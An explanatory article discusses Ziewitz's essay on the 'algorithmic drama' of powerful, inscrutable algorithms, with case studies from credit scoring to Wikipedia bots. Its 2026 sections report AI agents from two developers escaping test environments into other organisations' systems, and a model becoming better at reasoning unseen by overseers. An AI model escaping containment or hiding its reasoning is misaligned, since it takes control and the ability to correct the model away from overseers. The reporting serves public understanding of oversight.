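# Malte Ziewitz's "Governing Algorithms: Myth, Mess, and Methods" (2016)

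## The essay and the conference it came from

*Governing Algorithms: Myth, Mess, and Methods* (Ziewitz 2016) is an essay by the sociologist Malte Ziewitz on how scholars and policy makers talk about algorithms. It introduces a special issue of *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, a journal in science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how people make science and technology and use them in society. The essay opens at the end of a two-day conference at New York University, where sociologists, computer scientists, lawyers, anthropologists, designers and philosophers have discussed the role of algorithms in public life. As the last participants line up at the microphone, a young man says that it has all been extremely interesting, then asks, "what actually is an algorithm?"

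The question comes strangely late, because the conference had begun with an answer to it. Robert Tarjan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave one of the two opening talks, "Algorithms as a Computer Scientist Sees Them", according to NYU Law's report on the event. Ziewitz leaves that talk out of the scene. The young man may have missed it, but a definition from computer science would probably not have satisfied him anyway. Much of the second day concerned credit scores, financial trading, the ranking of information and a camera surveillance system, and few computer scientists would call any of these a single algorithm.

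### The textbook meaning and the public one

The computer scientist Donald Knuth sets out the textbook meaning at the start of *The Art of Computer Programming*. An algorithm is a limited list of rules that lays down, one operation after another, how to solve problems of a particular kind. Knuth's first example is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest whole number that divides two given positive whole numbers, *m* and *n*, without remainder. It has three steps:

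1. Divide *m* by *n* and call the remainder *r*.
2. If *r* is zero, stop. The answer is *n*.
3. Otherwise put *n* in the place of *m*, put *r* in the place of *n*, and go back to step 1.

With 119 and 544, the first round merely swaps the two numbers, because dividing 119 by 544 leaves a remainder of 119. Then 544 divided by 119 leaves 68, 119 divided by 68 leaves 51, 68 divided by 51 leaves 17, and 51 divided by 17 leaves 0, so the answer is 17. The procedure must end because each remainder is smaller than the number before it, and positive whole numbers cannot keep shrinking forever.

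Knuth lists five requirements for an algorithm. It must finish, every step must be precise, it takes zero or more inputs, it produces at least one output, and its operations must be basic enough that a person could in principle carry them out with pencil and paper. A cookbook recipe is not precise enough, because an instruction like "a dash of salt" makes sense to a trained cook but not to a computer. *The Role of Algorithms in Computing*, the first chapter of a textbook by Thomas Cormen and colleagues, defines an algorithm more briefly as a well-defined procedure that turns an input into an output, and uses sorting a list of numbers as an example. Neither definition makes algorithms mysterious, although some would take far too long to run. Knuth mentions one that would determine whether White can always win at chess, but doubts that anyone alive will see its result.

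In public debate, the word "algorithm" covers much more than it does for engineers. The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who spoke at the conference, later explained the difference in a draft essay, *Algorithm*. He writes that engineers begin with a model, a formal statement of the problem and the goal. For a search engine, the goal might be to raise the chance that a user clicks on one of the first five results. The algorithm comes afterwards and is only the series of steps that does the calculation efficiently. Journalists and most sociologists use "the algorithm" to mean the whole combination of the model, the goal, the data, the software, the machines and the many people who adjust them. STS scholars call such a combination a sociotechnical system.

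Gillespie finds the broad usage convenient but risky. A reporter can question the effects of Facebook's algorithm without knowing how its parts fit together. The shorthand also makes it easy to forget the people involved and to look for values in the wrong place. Someone who studied only what engineers call the algorithm might compare two methods of alphabetizing a list and never ask who chose alphabetical order and why.

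The two meanings still cause disagreement. In October 2021 a newspaper headline about Facebook's "giant algorithm" prompted the historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi, in *How Social Media's Giant Algorithm Shapes our Feeds*, to ask fellow historians on a mailing list whether the misuse should bother them. What the article described sounded to Ceruzzi like a complicated and sinister piece of software, quite unlike what Knuth had defined. Kimon Keramidas replied that Facebook's system is still a finite set of steps that gives the company the result it wants. Allan Olley compared the question to the old puzzle of how many grains make a heap. Olley guessed that Google's original method for ranking web pages had been an algorithm in Knuth's sense, and that continual additions had since turned it into a heap that people still called "an algorithm". Another contributor traced the supposedly proper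 meaning back no further than the late nineteenth century. Knuth's own history of the word also counts against any appeal to ancient usage, since it traces the word to the name of al-Khwārizmī, a ninth-century Persian textbook author, and shows that the older form, "algorism", long meant simply doing arithmetic with Arabic numerals.

### From provocation piece to journal issue

Ziewitz was a postdoctoral research fellow at New York University at the time of the conference and had moved to the Department of Science & Technology Studies at Cornell University by the time the essay came out. STS Infrastructures' *Malte Ziewitz Bio* (2021) describes Ziewitz as an assistant professor at Cornell as of July 2021, and as an ethnographer and sociologist who studies governance and regulation in digital networks. Ziewitz's research includes studies of patient feedback in British hospitals, the search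 engine optimisation industry and people who try to repair a broken credit score. Ziewitz also directed Cornell's Digital Due Process Clinic, a research programme that helps ordinary people understand and challenge automated scoring systems.

Ziewitz was writing about algorithms by 2011. A copy of the conference reading list, P2P Foundation's *Governing Algorithms*, includes his working paper from that year, "How to think about an algorithm?" The list gives a fair picture of the literature available in spring 2013. It includes Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and a 1977 law review article on whether computers should replace judges, but most entries date from the five or six years before the conference.

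The essay developed directly from a twelve-page discussion paper, *Governing Algorithms: A Provocation Piece* (Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz, 2013), which is dated 29 March 2013 and was posted online on 4 April. Solon Barocas, Sophie Hood and Ziewitz also sat on the conference's organising committee with Helen Nissenbaum, who directed the university's Information Law Institute. On 1 April, Ziewitz sent an announcement, *Governing Algorithms* (2013), to a mailing list with a programme of themes. The first was the idea of algorithms as an object of analysis, and another was "secrecy, obscurity, inscrutability".

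The conference took place on 16 and 17 May 2013. It ran for two hours on the Thursday afternoon and all day on the Friday, according to an events listing, Platform's *Governing Algorithms* (2013). Four main speakers each presented a paper in response to the provocation piece, and two discussants replied to each speaker. At least one paper must have been only loosely connected to the provocation piece, since Gillespie's "The Relevance of Algorithms" had already circulated in draft in 2012.

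Two people who attended the conference wrote accounts of it. Musiani (2013), in *Governance by algorithms*, reads its title as deliberately ambiguous, since people govern algorithms and algorithms govern people. Musiani repeats questions of both kinds from the provocation piece, including whether legal reasoning should shift to the coding of algorithms and what it would mean to resist them. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2013), in *Occupy algorithms*, notes the same double meaning and counts researchers from more than a dozen fields. Like the young man in Ziewitz's essay, Hardt evidently had difficulty, and admits to spending about an hour on the phrase "socio-technical performativity of algorithms" and then forgetting what it meant.

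The special issue took more than two years to publish. Two of the main speakers, Lucas Introna and Daniel Neyland, turned their papers into articles for it, and three of the discussants, Kate Crawford, Mike Ananny and Tal Zarsky, wrote the others. The articles went online one at a time. Lancaster University's record for Introna's *Algorithms, governance, and governmentality* (2016) gives an online date of 3 June 2015. The publisher's web address for Ziewitz's essay, as listed in the Social Media Collective's bibliography of the field, contains the date 30 September 2015. On 19 October the conference website, *Governing Algorithms* (2015), announced that the whole issue was available. The printed issue followed in January 2016 as volume 41, number 1, with the essay on pages 3 to 16. Some catalogues therefore date the essay to 2015, but scholars usually cite it as 2016.

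### What changed between 2013 and 2016

The abstracts of the provocation piece and the essay both open with the sentence "Algorithms have developed into somewhat of a modern myth," but differ after that.

In 2013 Barocas and colleagues followed it with quotations about what algorithms achieve: they compete for our living rooms, determine how a billion people find their way, and have written symphonies as moving as Beethoven's. The group then asked what algorithms actually "do", what role such statements give them, and how scholars could turn the "problem of algorithms" into something worth investigating. In the later abstract, Ziewitz replaces the quotations with a two-sided myth, in which algorithms rule our lives and are also too obscure for anyone to understand. His leading question is now what sustains this image.

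Obscurity was already on the list of themes for the 2013 conference, and Gillespie cites page 3 of the provocation piece on the danger that social scientists will treat the algorithm as an inscrutable thing that somehow explains a great deal. In the later abstract, Ziewitz makes obscurity half of the myth itself.

The purpose also changed. In 2013, the three authors set out to "trouble the coherence of the algorithm as an analytical category", that is, to make readers doubt that the word refers to one kind of thing. In the essay, Ziewitz uses nearly the same phrase to describe what a growing number of other researchers have already begun to do. Their work raises the question of why anyone should go on studying algorithms if the category is not coherent. The 2013 abstract doesn't answer this, but the 2016 abstract begins to, by proposing to treat algorithms as "sensitizing devices" that help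 scholars rethink their assumptions.

### The debate that the essay answers

Between the conference and the special issue, algorithms became a common public worry. Ziewitz quotes a 2014 White House report on the fear that people will lose their autonomy to "an impenetrable set of algorithms". In 2013 the publisher Tim O'Reilly had called for "algorithmic regulation", and the idea set off arguments about accountability, fairness, bias and due process. Some scholars made larger claims, such as Paolo Totaro and Domenico Ninno, who in 2014 presented the algorithm as a key to interpreting modernity. Ziewitz remarks in a footnote that "algorithm" had replaced words such as "technology", "system" and "digital media", and that newspapers invoked it in headlines as both a problem and a solution. New York University held a second conference on 28 February 2015, this time on accountability, and the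 organisers wrote in NYU Law's *Algorithms and Accountability Conference* that concern about algorithmic decisions had grown since the first.

The best-known phrase from these years is the title of a 2015 book by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, *The Black Box Society*. A black box is a device whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose workings stay hidden. When Pasquale spoke at the 2013 conference, NYU Law gave the forthcoming book's subtitle as "Technologies of Search, Reputation, and Finance". The published subtitle was "The Secret Algorithms That Control Money and Information", as shown in the heading of Chander's (2017) review, *The Racist Algorithm?*. The change added secrecy and control, the two sides of the myth in Ziewitz's abstract.

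Pasquale's argument was more complicated than the subtitle. In Hardt's summary of the conference paper, Pasquale blamed the financial industry for using algorithms to justify arbitrary and often unfair practices and to get around regulation, and attributed the failures of credit scoring largely to a lack of transparency. Zarsky replied to Pasquale on the same panel and disagreed about transparency, with counterarguments that Hardt thought were excellent.

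In 2013, the industry defended secrecy by arguing that people would manipulate a score once they knew how it worked, and Hardt thought this was a reasonable point. Hardt's example is the number of books in a family's home, which is said to predict success at school. If a school used that number to select pupils, parents would buy more books and the number would stop being a good predictor. Both critics and defenders of secrecy assumed that the black box contains something definite that a company could disclose or withhold. Ziewitz goes on to examine this assumption.

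### The thesis

Ziewitz makes three claims. First, scholars and policy makers have made "the algorithm" into a character in a story, the "algorithmic drama", in which it is introduced as powerful and then turns out to be impossible to understand. Second, when researchers study a particular case closely, they find many people, data, organisations and practices instead of this character, so the word may not name any single thing. Third, the character is still worth studying because people use it to deal with real problems. Scholars can treat it as what the sociologist Herbert Blumer called a sensitizing concept, which guides where they look without fixing in advance what they will find.

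The essay discusses these claims under three themes. Agency is the capacity to act that people attribute to algorithms, inscrutability is the supposed impossibility of knowing how an algorithm works, and normativity refers to the ways algorithms carry or enforce judgements about what ought to be. In the abstract and once in the body, Ziewitz calls the inscrutability theme by its opposite, transparency.

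## The myth of the powerful and inscrutable algorithm

The algorithmic drama has two acts. In the first, writers present algorithms as powerful by making "algorithms" the subject of active verbs and by listing the fields that algorithms affect. Ziewitz mentions a 2012 list by the author Christopher Steiner that includes stock prices, espionage, movie ratings, medical diagnosis and gambling. Because these fields have little in common, the list suggests that algorithms matter almost everywhere. With his 1999 slogan "code is law", the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had treated computer code as a fairly static limit on what people can do. Ziewitz thinks talk of algorithms adds the idea of a subtler, seemingly autonomous kind of activity, which recalls earlier work on artificial intelligence.

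In the second act, writers try to explain how algorithms exercise this power and find that they can't. The communication scholar C. W. Anderson, for instance, wrote in 2011 of a "black box" that seems to do far more than add up people's preferences. As a remedy, some writers want companies to disclose how their systems work. Others suggest reverse engineering, in which an outsider varies the inputs and infers the rules from the outputs, or an audit, which tests a system methodically for problems such as discrimination.

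The second act leads back to the first, because people tend to read the opacity as a further sign of power, which in turn makes the opacity more worrying. This loop is the most original part of the description, but Ziewitz gives it a single sentence, without an example or a citation. The inference people make is also weak, because a badly designed program that achieves nothing can be just as hard to understand as an influential one. Secrecy is better evidence of an organisation's power than of an algorithm's. A lender that can refuse to explain a credit score, for example, has power over the applicant.

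### The Diakopoulos passage

Ziewitz illustrates the drama with three sentences from Diakopoulos's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2015), an article on how journalists can investigate algorithms. Ziewitz picks out four verb phrases from these sentences but does not examine them individually.

The first verb is "adjudicate". Nicholas Diakopoulos writes that algorithms and the data that feed them adjudicate many decisions in our lives, citing search engines, online news, education, markets, political campaigns, the design of public spaces, welfare and public safety. Adjudicating is the work of a judge, who hears a case, weighs it and answers for the ruling. The verb attributes this authority to the algorithm and leaves out the official who bought the software and acts on its results.

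Next, Diakopoulos writes that algorithms can "make mistakes". A program that follows its instructions exactly makes a mistake only by some outside standard, such as what its designer intended or what the law requires. The phrase treats the program as a fallible official and leaves open whose standard it failed. Saying that algorithms "operate with biases" likewise places the bias inside the algorithm, although it may come from old records or a manager's choice of goal. By the third sentence, algorithms "exercise their power and influence". This wording assumes that they have power, so Diakopoulos no longer needs to argue for it and says only that the public lacks clarity about how they use it.

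The three sentences contain both acts but not the loop, because Diakopoulos assumes that algorithms are powerful before mentioning that they are opaque, and never infers one from the other.

Diakopoulos was also more careful than the list of verbs suggests. The subject of the first sentence includes data as well as algorithms, and "arguably" softens the second. The article's abstract begins with decisions that can "amplify the power of businesses and governments", so it places the power in human organisations. An earlier report by Diakopoulos fits the drama better. The summary in the Tow Center's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* calls algorithms the "new power brokers in society", lists obstacles to transparency, including trade secrets and complexity, and recommends reverse engineering. In the text of the report, Columbia Journalism Review's *algorithmic accountability on the investigation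 of black boxes*, Diakopoulos moves from the textbook meaning of "algorithm" to the public one within a few paragraphs. He first counts a child doing long division as carrying out an algorithm, then calls autonomous decision-making the "crux of algorithmic power".

### Why the story appeals

Ziewitz admits to speculating about why people find the drama so compelling, but mainly suggests that political language already favours the lone decision maker over more complicated realities. People are used to asking what such familiar political figures decided, whether they explained themselves, and whether the decision was fair. These are questions about agency, transparency and normativity. Someone who treats the algorithm as another such figure can ask the same questions about it without first working out what kind of thing it is.

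This template is convenient, and it helps people express real complaints. A rejected applicant who says the algorithm turned them down at least makes the rejection sound like a decision that somebody should defend. But the template also produces the puzzle the conference ended with. Once people have given the algorithm a politician's role, they want to know who or what is playing it, and the only answer they get from the drama, in Ziewitz's summary, is that we don't know, "but it surely is very powerful".

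The explanation is plausible but very general. Markets, bureaucracies and "the media" can also be portrayed as the lone decision maker, so it does not show why algorithms became so prominent in the 2010s. Ziewitz also borrows Adrian Mackenzie's suggestion that algorithms are both easy to imitate and forbiddingly complex, which is at least specific to algorithms.

### What makes it a myth

Ziewitz takes his sense of "myth" from the communication scholar Vincent Mosco, for whom myths are stories that help people live with social contradictions they can never fully resolve. This differs from the everyday sense of a common false belief. Among the many historical examples in Mosco's *From Here to Banality* (2002) is a British ambassador who toasted the transatlantic telegraph in 1858 as a promoter of world peace and harmony. Later enthusiasts expected world peace from radio, and then from television.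 Each time the hope failed, people forgot the failure and attached the hope to the next invention. Mosco cares less about disproving this promise, which is easy, than about explaining why it kept attracting believers.

Ziewitz also cites a more exact account of myth by the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. In *The Structural Study of Myth*, Lévi-Strauss (1955) argues that a myth supplies a logical model for overcoming a contradiction. His main example is the story of Oedipus. He supposes a culture that believes human beings first grew out of the earth but also knows that every child has two parents. The myth sets beside this contradiction a second opposition, between valuing family ties too much (Oedipus marries his mother) and valuing them too little (he kills his father). The two oppositions have the same shape, which makes the original problem easier to live with. Because the contradiction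 is real, no version of the story can settle it, so people keep producing slightly different versions, and the myth grows "spiral-wise" until they lose interest in the problem.

The spiral resembles the loop in the algorithmic drama. However, Ziewitz never states which contradiction the drama helps people to live with. Power and obscurity do not contradict each other, since a secret police force can have both. A better candidate is that people write algorithms as definite steps but still cannot explain what the resulting systems do. "The algorithm" would then be a useful character because people could attribute those results to it. This reading goes beyond the text, but without something like it, calling the drama a "myth" adds little to calling it a "popular story".

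It also matters who tells the story. A reviewer of Mosco's later book for the Institute for the Future, a research organisation, agreed with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre that myths are living or dead rather than true or false. But the reviewer objected that internet users had kept the myth of cyberspace alive, and that the commentators Mosco discussed had merely supplied material for it. The same objection applies to Ziewitz, whose examples come mostly from scholars and other professional writers and show little about what the drama does for someone waiting for a credit decision.

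The essay compares the drama with Adam Smith's "invisible hand". In *The Wealth of Nations*, the hand leads a merchant to benefit society even though he thinks only of private gain. The economist Gavin Kennedy, whom Ziewitz cites here, argued in 2009 that Smith meant this as a metaphor and that later economists built it into a theory of markets. In both stories, a single unseen author gets credit for an order that many people produce together. Ziewitz also mentions Charles Darwin's "natural selection". Biologists have excellent evidence for natural selection, so a story about the origins of order can evidently be a myth in this sense and still be correct.

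Such stories can also affect policy. Mosco recalls Bill Gates's promise that computer networks would bring "friction-free capitalism", the triumph of Adam Smith's free market, and so make government regulation unnecessary. In Mosco's account, deregulation then left telecommunications companies free to inflate their forecasts and share prices, and the crash that followed eliminated 500,000 jobs in the US industry.

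### A claim about talk, and the evidence for it

Algorithms can still be powerful. Ziewitz describes how people talk about them, and how people talk about a technology is a poor guide to whether its effects are large or small. In Mosco's history of electricity, a single arc light in a shop window could draw a crowd in 1880, but electricity had its greatest material effect later, when it had become ordinary and nobody marvelled at it. Ziewitz writes that the drama's assumptions are hard to maintain after careful empirical work, but this concerns the idea of a single actor with effects of its own, and a ranking system made of many parts and many people can still ruin a small business.

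Ziewitz offers little evidence for his claim about how people talk about algorithms. He analyses one passage at length and adds short quotations and citations, all chosen because they fit. He says that "much recent talk" follows the script, but provides no sample or count. A researcher could test this by drawing articles at random, recording who or what is the subject of each sentence about a decision, and checking whether writers who stress opacity also attribute more power to algorithms. The last step would test the loop between opacity and power, which is the part of the claim with the least support.

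Kitchin's *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms* (2014) offers another example. It lists tasks that algorithms shape, from encryption to route planning, then describes algorithms as "black boxed" and often "out of control". Similarly, Diakopoulos, writing in ACM Queue in 2016, groups municipal fraud detection with teacher rankings and Uber's prices. The two examples are not independent, because Kitchin opens with an earlier version of the same Diakopoulos passage. They show that the language circulated among researchers, but not how common it was. Kitchin also stresses the people, laws and finance that surround algorithms, so a writer can use the drama's vocabulary and correct it in the same paper.

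A critic might reply that people talk about the power of algorithms because algorithms do harm. In May 2016, a few months after the printed issue appeared, the news organisation ProPublica began a series on software that scores people on their risk of committing another crime. In *The Algorithms Beat*, Diakopoulos credits the series with exposing racial bias in scores that courts use. To a defendant with an unfairly high score, an essay about the grammar of "adjudicate" may seem irrelevant. In a talk published by openDemocracy as *surveillance power and communication*, the speaker mentions Ziewitz and criticises the approach for a different reason. The speaker argues that even scholars who treat the algorithm only as a sensitizing concept often keep it at the centre of their research and risk forgetting why questions of power mattered.

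Ziewitz replies that the essay does not set out to debunk anything. He argues that those who join in the drama take on assumptions they cannot defend, while those who dismiss it lose sight of an important part of public debate. This answers the charge that the essay denies harm. It helps the defendant less, because the essay offers no way to tell when talk of an algorithm's power is justified. ProPublica had to compare scores with outcomes to find that out. After such a comparison, the analysis can add the question of who chose the score, who sold it and who relied on it in court.

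### Agency in 2026: the European inquiries

Ziewitz wrote before today's AI systems existed, so applying the drama to them extends his essay. One recent case concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. In the summer of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

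The news coverage would fit into the first act. In Stanciuc's article, agents "broke out" and "hacked", and the summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) mentions "rogue models escaping". The officials, however, wrote to the companies. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must reduce risks, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, although the Act exempts research and lawyers dispute whether it covers events during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, spoke in both ways. She said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and then promised to ensure that companies follow the rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which repeats the remarks from Euronews.

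Ziewitz's analysis helps distinguish the character in the headlines from the parties with legal duties. It also shows how "rogue" could work as an excuse, since a company may look less responsible for a model that escaped than for one it failed to contain.

But active verbs applied to machines are harder to dismiss than they were in 2015. Unlike a credit-scoring formula, an AI agent can look for a way around an obstacle and choose its own next step, and its developers may learn only afterwards what it did. To decide whether a company should have foreseen a breach, investigators need to know what the agent did and what led it to do so. The algorithmic drama makes readers suspicious of sentences with a machine as their subject, but it doesn't help them decide which of those sentences are accurate.

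### Inscrutability in 2026: readable neurons

Research on neural networks, the kind of software behind current AI models, has tested the second act in a different way. A network consists of many small units called neurons, and researchers had long found that one neuron could respond to unrelated things. A neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack concepts together more or less arbitrarily, so nobody could read the networks directly.

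In October, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that early model were readable, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

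In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The inputs that activate one neuron look incoherent, for example, but it simply adds the name "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behaviour in a model.

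These results support Ziewitz's doubt that inscrutability is a fixed property of algorithms, because the cat-and-car neuron stayed the same while researchers' methods and assumptions changed. However, understanding parts of a model does not mean understanding the whole. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to the news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that, across 23 open models tested, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text but a larger number of them. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

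Secrecy is a separate obstacle from complexity. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether interpretability techniques work on models with unpublished designs. A regulator could overcome secrecy by demanding access, but no legal order would make a network simpler. Ziewitz discusses the two together as inscrutability, which works for describing how people talk about algorithms, but choosing a remedy requires separating them.

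*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so overseers who rely on reading that reasoning may catch less. The researchers' concern that models will become harder to monitor rests partly on this measured ability, whereas people in Ziewitz's drama infer an algorithm's power from its opacity.

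## From myth to mess, and how to study it

Ziewitz's doubts about the algorithmic drama come from case studies. The essay reviews work by historians, sociologists and anthropologists under the themes of agency, inscrutability and normativity. These scholars recast the single algorithm as something else, such as a sociotechnical system, a "material history", an order or a culture. The "mess" of the title is the tangle of people, data, organisations and practices they find, although Ziewitz never defines the word. In *After Method* (2004), a well-known STS book about mess, John Law goes further and argues that research methods help to create the realities they describe. Ziewitz's essay doesn't cite the book or depend on that claim.

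### Agency: scorecards and bots

Credit scores began as printed cards. Poon (2007) recounts in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* that the Californian company Fair, Isaac installed the first commercially produced scorecards at a finance company in 1958. A clerk asked the applicant set questions, looked up the points for each answer and added them up. The designers used addition because the clerks had no calculators and found multiplication harder.

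To make a card, Fair, Isaac's analysts had to find out how well earlier borrowers had repaid their loans. They travelled to loan offices, photographed the paper files page by page and shipped the film to California. Housewives working at home then converted the handwritten records into number codes for a few cents per application. "You couldn't just copy it," a former coder told Poon, because coders had to interpret the payment records.

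The analysts also had to decide what counted as a bad borrower. They compared each person's details at application with the state of the account at a later date. A borrower who looked good on that date might look bad a few months later, and lenders disagreed about how many missed payments were too many. Managers then chose the cutoff score. Because each card described only one lender's customers, the same person could be a different risk at every lender. If a clerk turned someone away in 1960, the decision depended on the coders, analysts and managers as well as the arithmetic on the card.

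In Poon's account, the scorecard itself still had an effect. In the early 1980s, banks that mailed out credit card offers used rules that excluded anyone who failed a single condition. Fair, Isaac's new product, PreScore, instead weighed a person's characteristics against one another. Partly because of this design, lenders could now move the cutoff up or down, reach people whom the old rules had excluded, and offer cards to people who had never asked for one.

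Wikipedia's bots, programs that edit or monitor the encyclopaedia automatically, also depend on their surroundings. Geiger (2014), in *Bots, bespoke code, and the materiality of software platforms*, describes running one from a desktop computer in a Washington apartment to track discussions about deleting articles. Wikipedia's Bot Approval Group had to approve it first, and Geiger lowered its editing rate to satisfy the group. On 1 June 2009, after a break-up, Geiger moved out, unplugged the computer and never restarted the bot. The code survived in backups but did nothing. Geiger argues that treating code as law while ignoring such conditions is like discussing the law without mentioning courts or police.

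In January 2011, another bot, ClueBot NG, made 13.7% of all edits that reversed someone's change. When its volunteer-run servers failed for days at a time that spring, editors took almost twice as long to remove unwanted material. Geiger uses these outages to show that the bot's power depended on somebody's server. The outages are equally good evidence that the bot had power, since the encyclopaedia worked differently without it.

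### Inscrutability: six methods and a stock exchange

For the second theme, Ziewitz refers to Kitchin, who describes six ways to research algorithms and recommends combining them because each has its own weaknesses.

| Method | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code or an outline of it | How the rules turn inputs into outputs, and how they changed between versions | Large programs are often so tangled that even their makers struggle to follow them |
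| Writing an algorithm and reflecting on the experience | The choices involved in turning a task into rules | Researchers find it hard to be detached about their own work |
| Reverse engineering | Which inputs seem to matter | The picture is rough, and companies try to block automated tests |
| Interviewing designers or joining a coding team | What the designers intended and argued about | The studies Kitchin cites say little about the algorithms themselves |
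| Studying the laws, firms, finance and machines around the algorithm | Why an organisation automated the task at all | It takes a large case study, preferably by a team |
| Watching the algorithm at work | How its results differ from its design | Results in one setting may not hold in another |

Opening a company's files would remove secrecy but not complexity, and even readable code would not record what its designers had argued about.

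Algorithms can also force people to explain things they had left vague. Ziewitz takes this point from Fabian Muniesa's research on the Arizona Stock Exchange, a private computer system that started in 1990, collected orders to buy and sell shares, and set a single price at each auction. In *Le marché comme solution informatique*, Muniesa (2007) explains the trouble such systems caused for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A 1934 law defined an exchange partly as something that does what a stock exchange is generally understood to do. This circular definition could not settle whether a computer network that matched orders was an exchange or a broker. In 1997 the regulator suggested sorting trading systems by their volume and how they arrived at prices, so it had to put into words what a market does. Muniesa later called such episodes "trials of explicitness" in *Is a stock exchange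 a computer solution?* (2011).

Muniesa observes that the more fully someone describes a market mechanism, the closer the description is to a working product, which its owner can protect as intellectual property. Automation may therefore make a company spell out its assumptions and also give it a reason to hide them. Spelling out assumptions in this way is not the openness that critics of secret credit scores want.

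### Normativity: where the values are

Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson, in *Is there an ethics of algorithms?*, argue that some algorithms contain value judgements. Their example is software that classifies cells in medical images as diseased or healthy. Suppose it rates each cell from 0 to 100. A threshold of 40 catches more diseased cells than a threshold of 60, but also flags more healthy ones. Two designers who agree on all the facts may still choose different thresholds, because one is more worried about missing a disease and the other about false alarms. Kraemer and colleagues exempt algorithms such as those that alphabetize words, since only one output is correct.

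Ziewitz sides with Anderson and Sharrock (2013), who criticise this view in *Ethical algorithms*. By his account, they object that people take the ethical features of algorithms for granted and end up in "muddles". They argue that the objectivity of a judgement is guaranteed by the "observable, reviewable, accountable use of the practices" involved. In the medical example, this would mean that a count of diseased cells is sound because laboratory staff can see how a colleague reached it, check it and ask for reasons. Searching the code for values would miss these practices.

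The two sides are closer than Ziewitz suggests, because he leaves out the word "some" when he summarises Kraemer and colleagues. Their example also holds despite his criticism, because the choice of threshold affects which cells staff can review. Staff may carefully review every cell the software flags and still never see the diseased cells that a high threshold left unflagged.

### Is there a "they"?

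Ziewitz's argument from these studies has four steps:

1. Close studies of algorithms find many different things.
2. So there may be no "they", no single kind of thing that the word names.
3. However, scholars who drop the figure of the algorithm lose sight of an important part of public debate.
4. So they should keep it as a sensitizing concept.

The move from step 1 to step 2 is weak. Bicycles and container ships have little in common, but "vehicle" is still a useful word. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about games, which resemble one another in overlapping ways without all sharing one feature. A thing also doesn't disappear when researchers show what it depends on. In a review of the anthropology of algorithms, Schinkel writes that expeditions in search of algorithms "return empty-handed". But Poon, who found coders, paper files and loan offices, could still follow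 the scorecard from 1958 to the early 1990s and identify when its design changed.

The evidence for step 1 is also selective, as Ziewitz acknowledges. Most of the researchers he cites specialise in tracing connections between technology and society, and they would probably find similarly tangled connections behind a bridge or a tax form.

Narrower technical categories can still help researchers choose their methods. Jarke, Prietl and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Regimes* (2024), distinguish programs whose rules a person has written from machine learning, in which software infers the rules from data. A researcher can read a simple sorting program and see what happens at each step. With machine learning, the researcher also has to look at the data, where it came from and the people who trained the system.

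Introna has a more philosophical argument for step 2. A line in a sorting program compares two numbers in order to swap them, the swaps sort a list, and somebody may want the sorted list to give an award. The code, the programmer or a manager may seem to be the one acting, depending on which part of this chain an observer looks at. Introna draws on Law and Marianne Lien, who wrote of fish that "There is no 'salmon' behind the various practices that do salmon." Introna accepts that the argument applies to every mixture of people and things. It therefore gives no special reason to doubt algorithms, and Introna has to explain separately why they cause particular concern.

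A more modest version of step 2 is easier to defend. The things people call algorithms do not all have the same powers, so a general claim about what "algorithms" do needs evidence from particular cases. This version is enough for step 3, because bank clerks and journalists talk about "the algorithm" whether or not the category is coherent, and scholars can study what they achieve by talking this way.

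### Two ways to study a refused loan

Blumer contrasted sensitizing concepts with definitive ones in a 1954 article, which he reprinted in the 1969 book that Ziewitz cites. A definitive concept lists the features that all members of a class share, so a researcher can check whether something belongs, while a sensitizing concept only suggests where to look. Blumer thought sociology's main concepts, such as culture and institutions, were sensitizing because they take a different form in each case, and the researcher has to discover that form. He still expected researchers to test these concepts against cases and improve them.

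Ziewitz borrows the term without discussing the contrast, and does not say how to test or improve the concept of the algorithm. He also goes beyond Blumer in describing algorithms as devices that "help enact the problems they account for". Seaver's *Algorithms as culture* (2017) is more practical and offers ethnographers tactics that don't require identifying one algorithm or gaining access to a company.

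Suppose that a bank refuses a woman a car loan and the clerk tells her that "the algorithm" scored her too low. A researcher with a definitive concept would first decide what counts as the algorithm, perhaps the formula that produces the score together with the cutoff. The questions would then be:

- Which facts about the applicant did the formula use, and how much did each one count?
- How far below the cutoff was she, and what would have lifted her above it?
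- Did the program calculate the score as its designers had specified?
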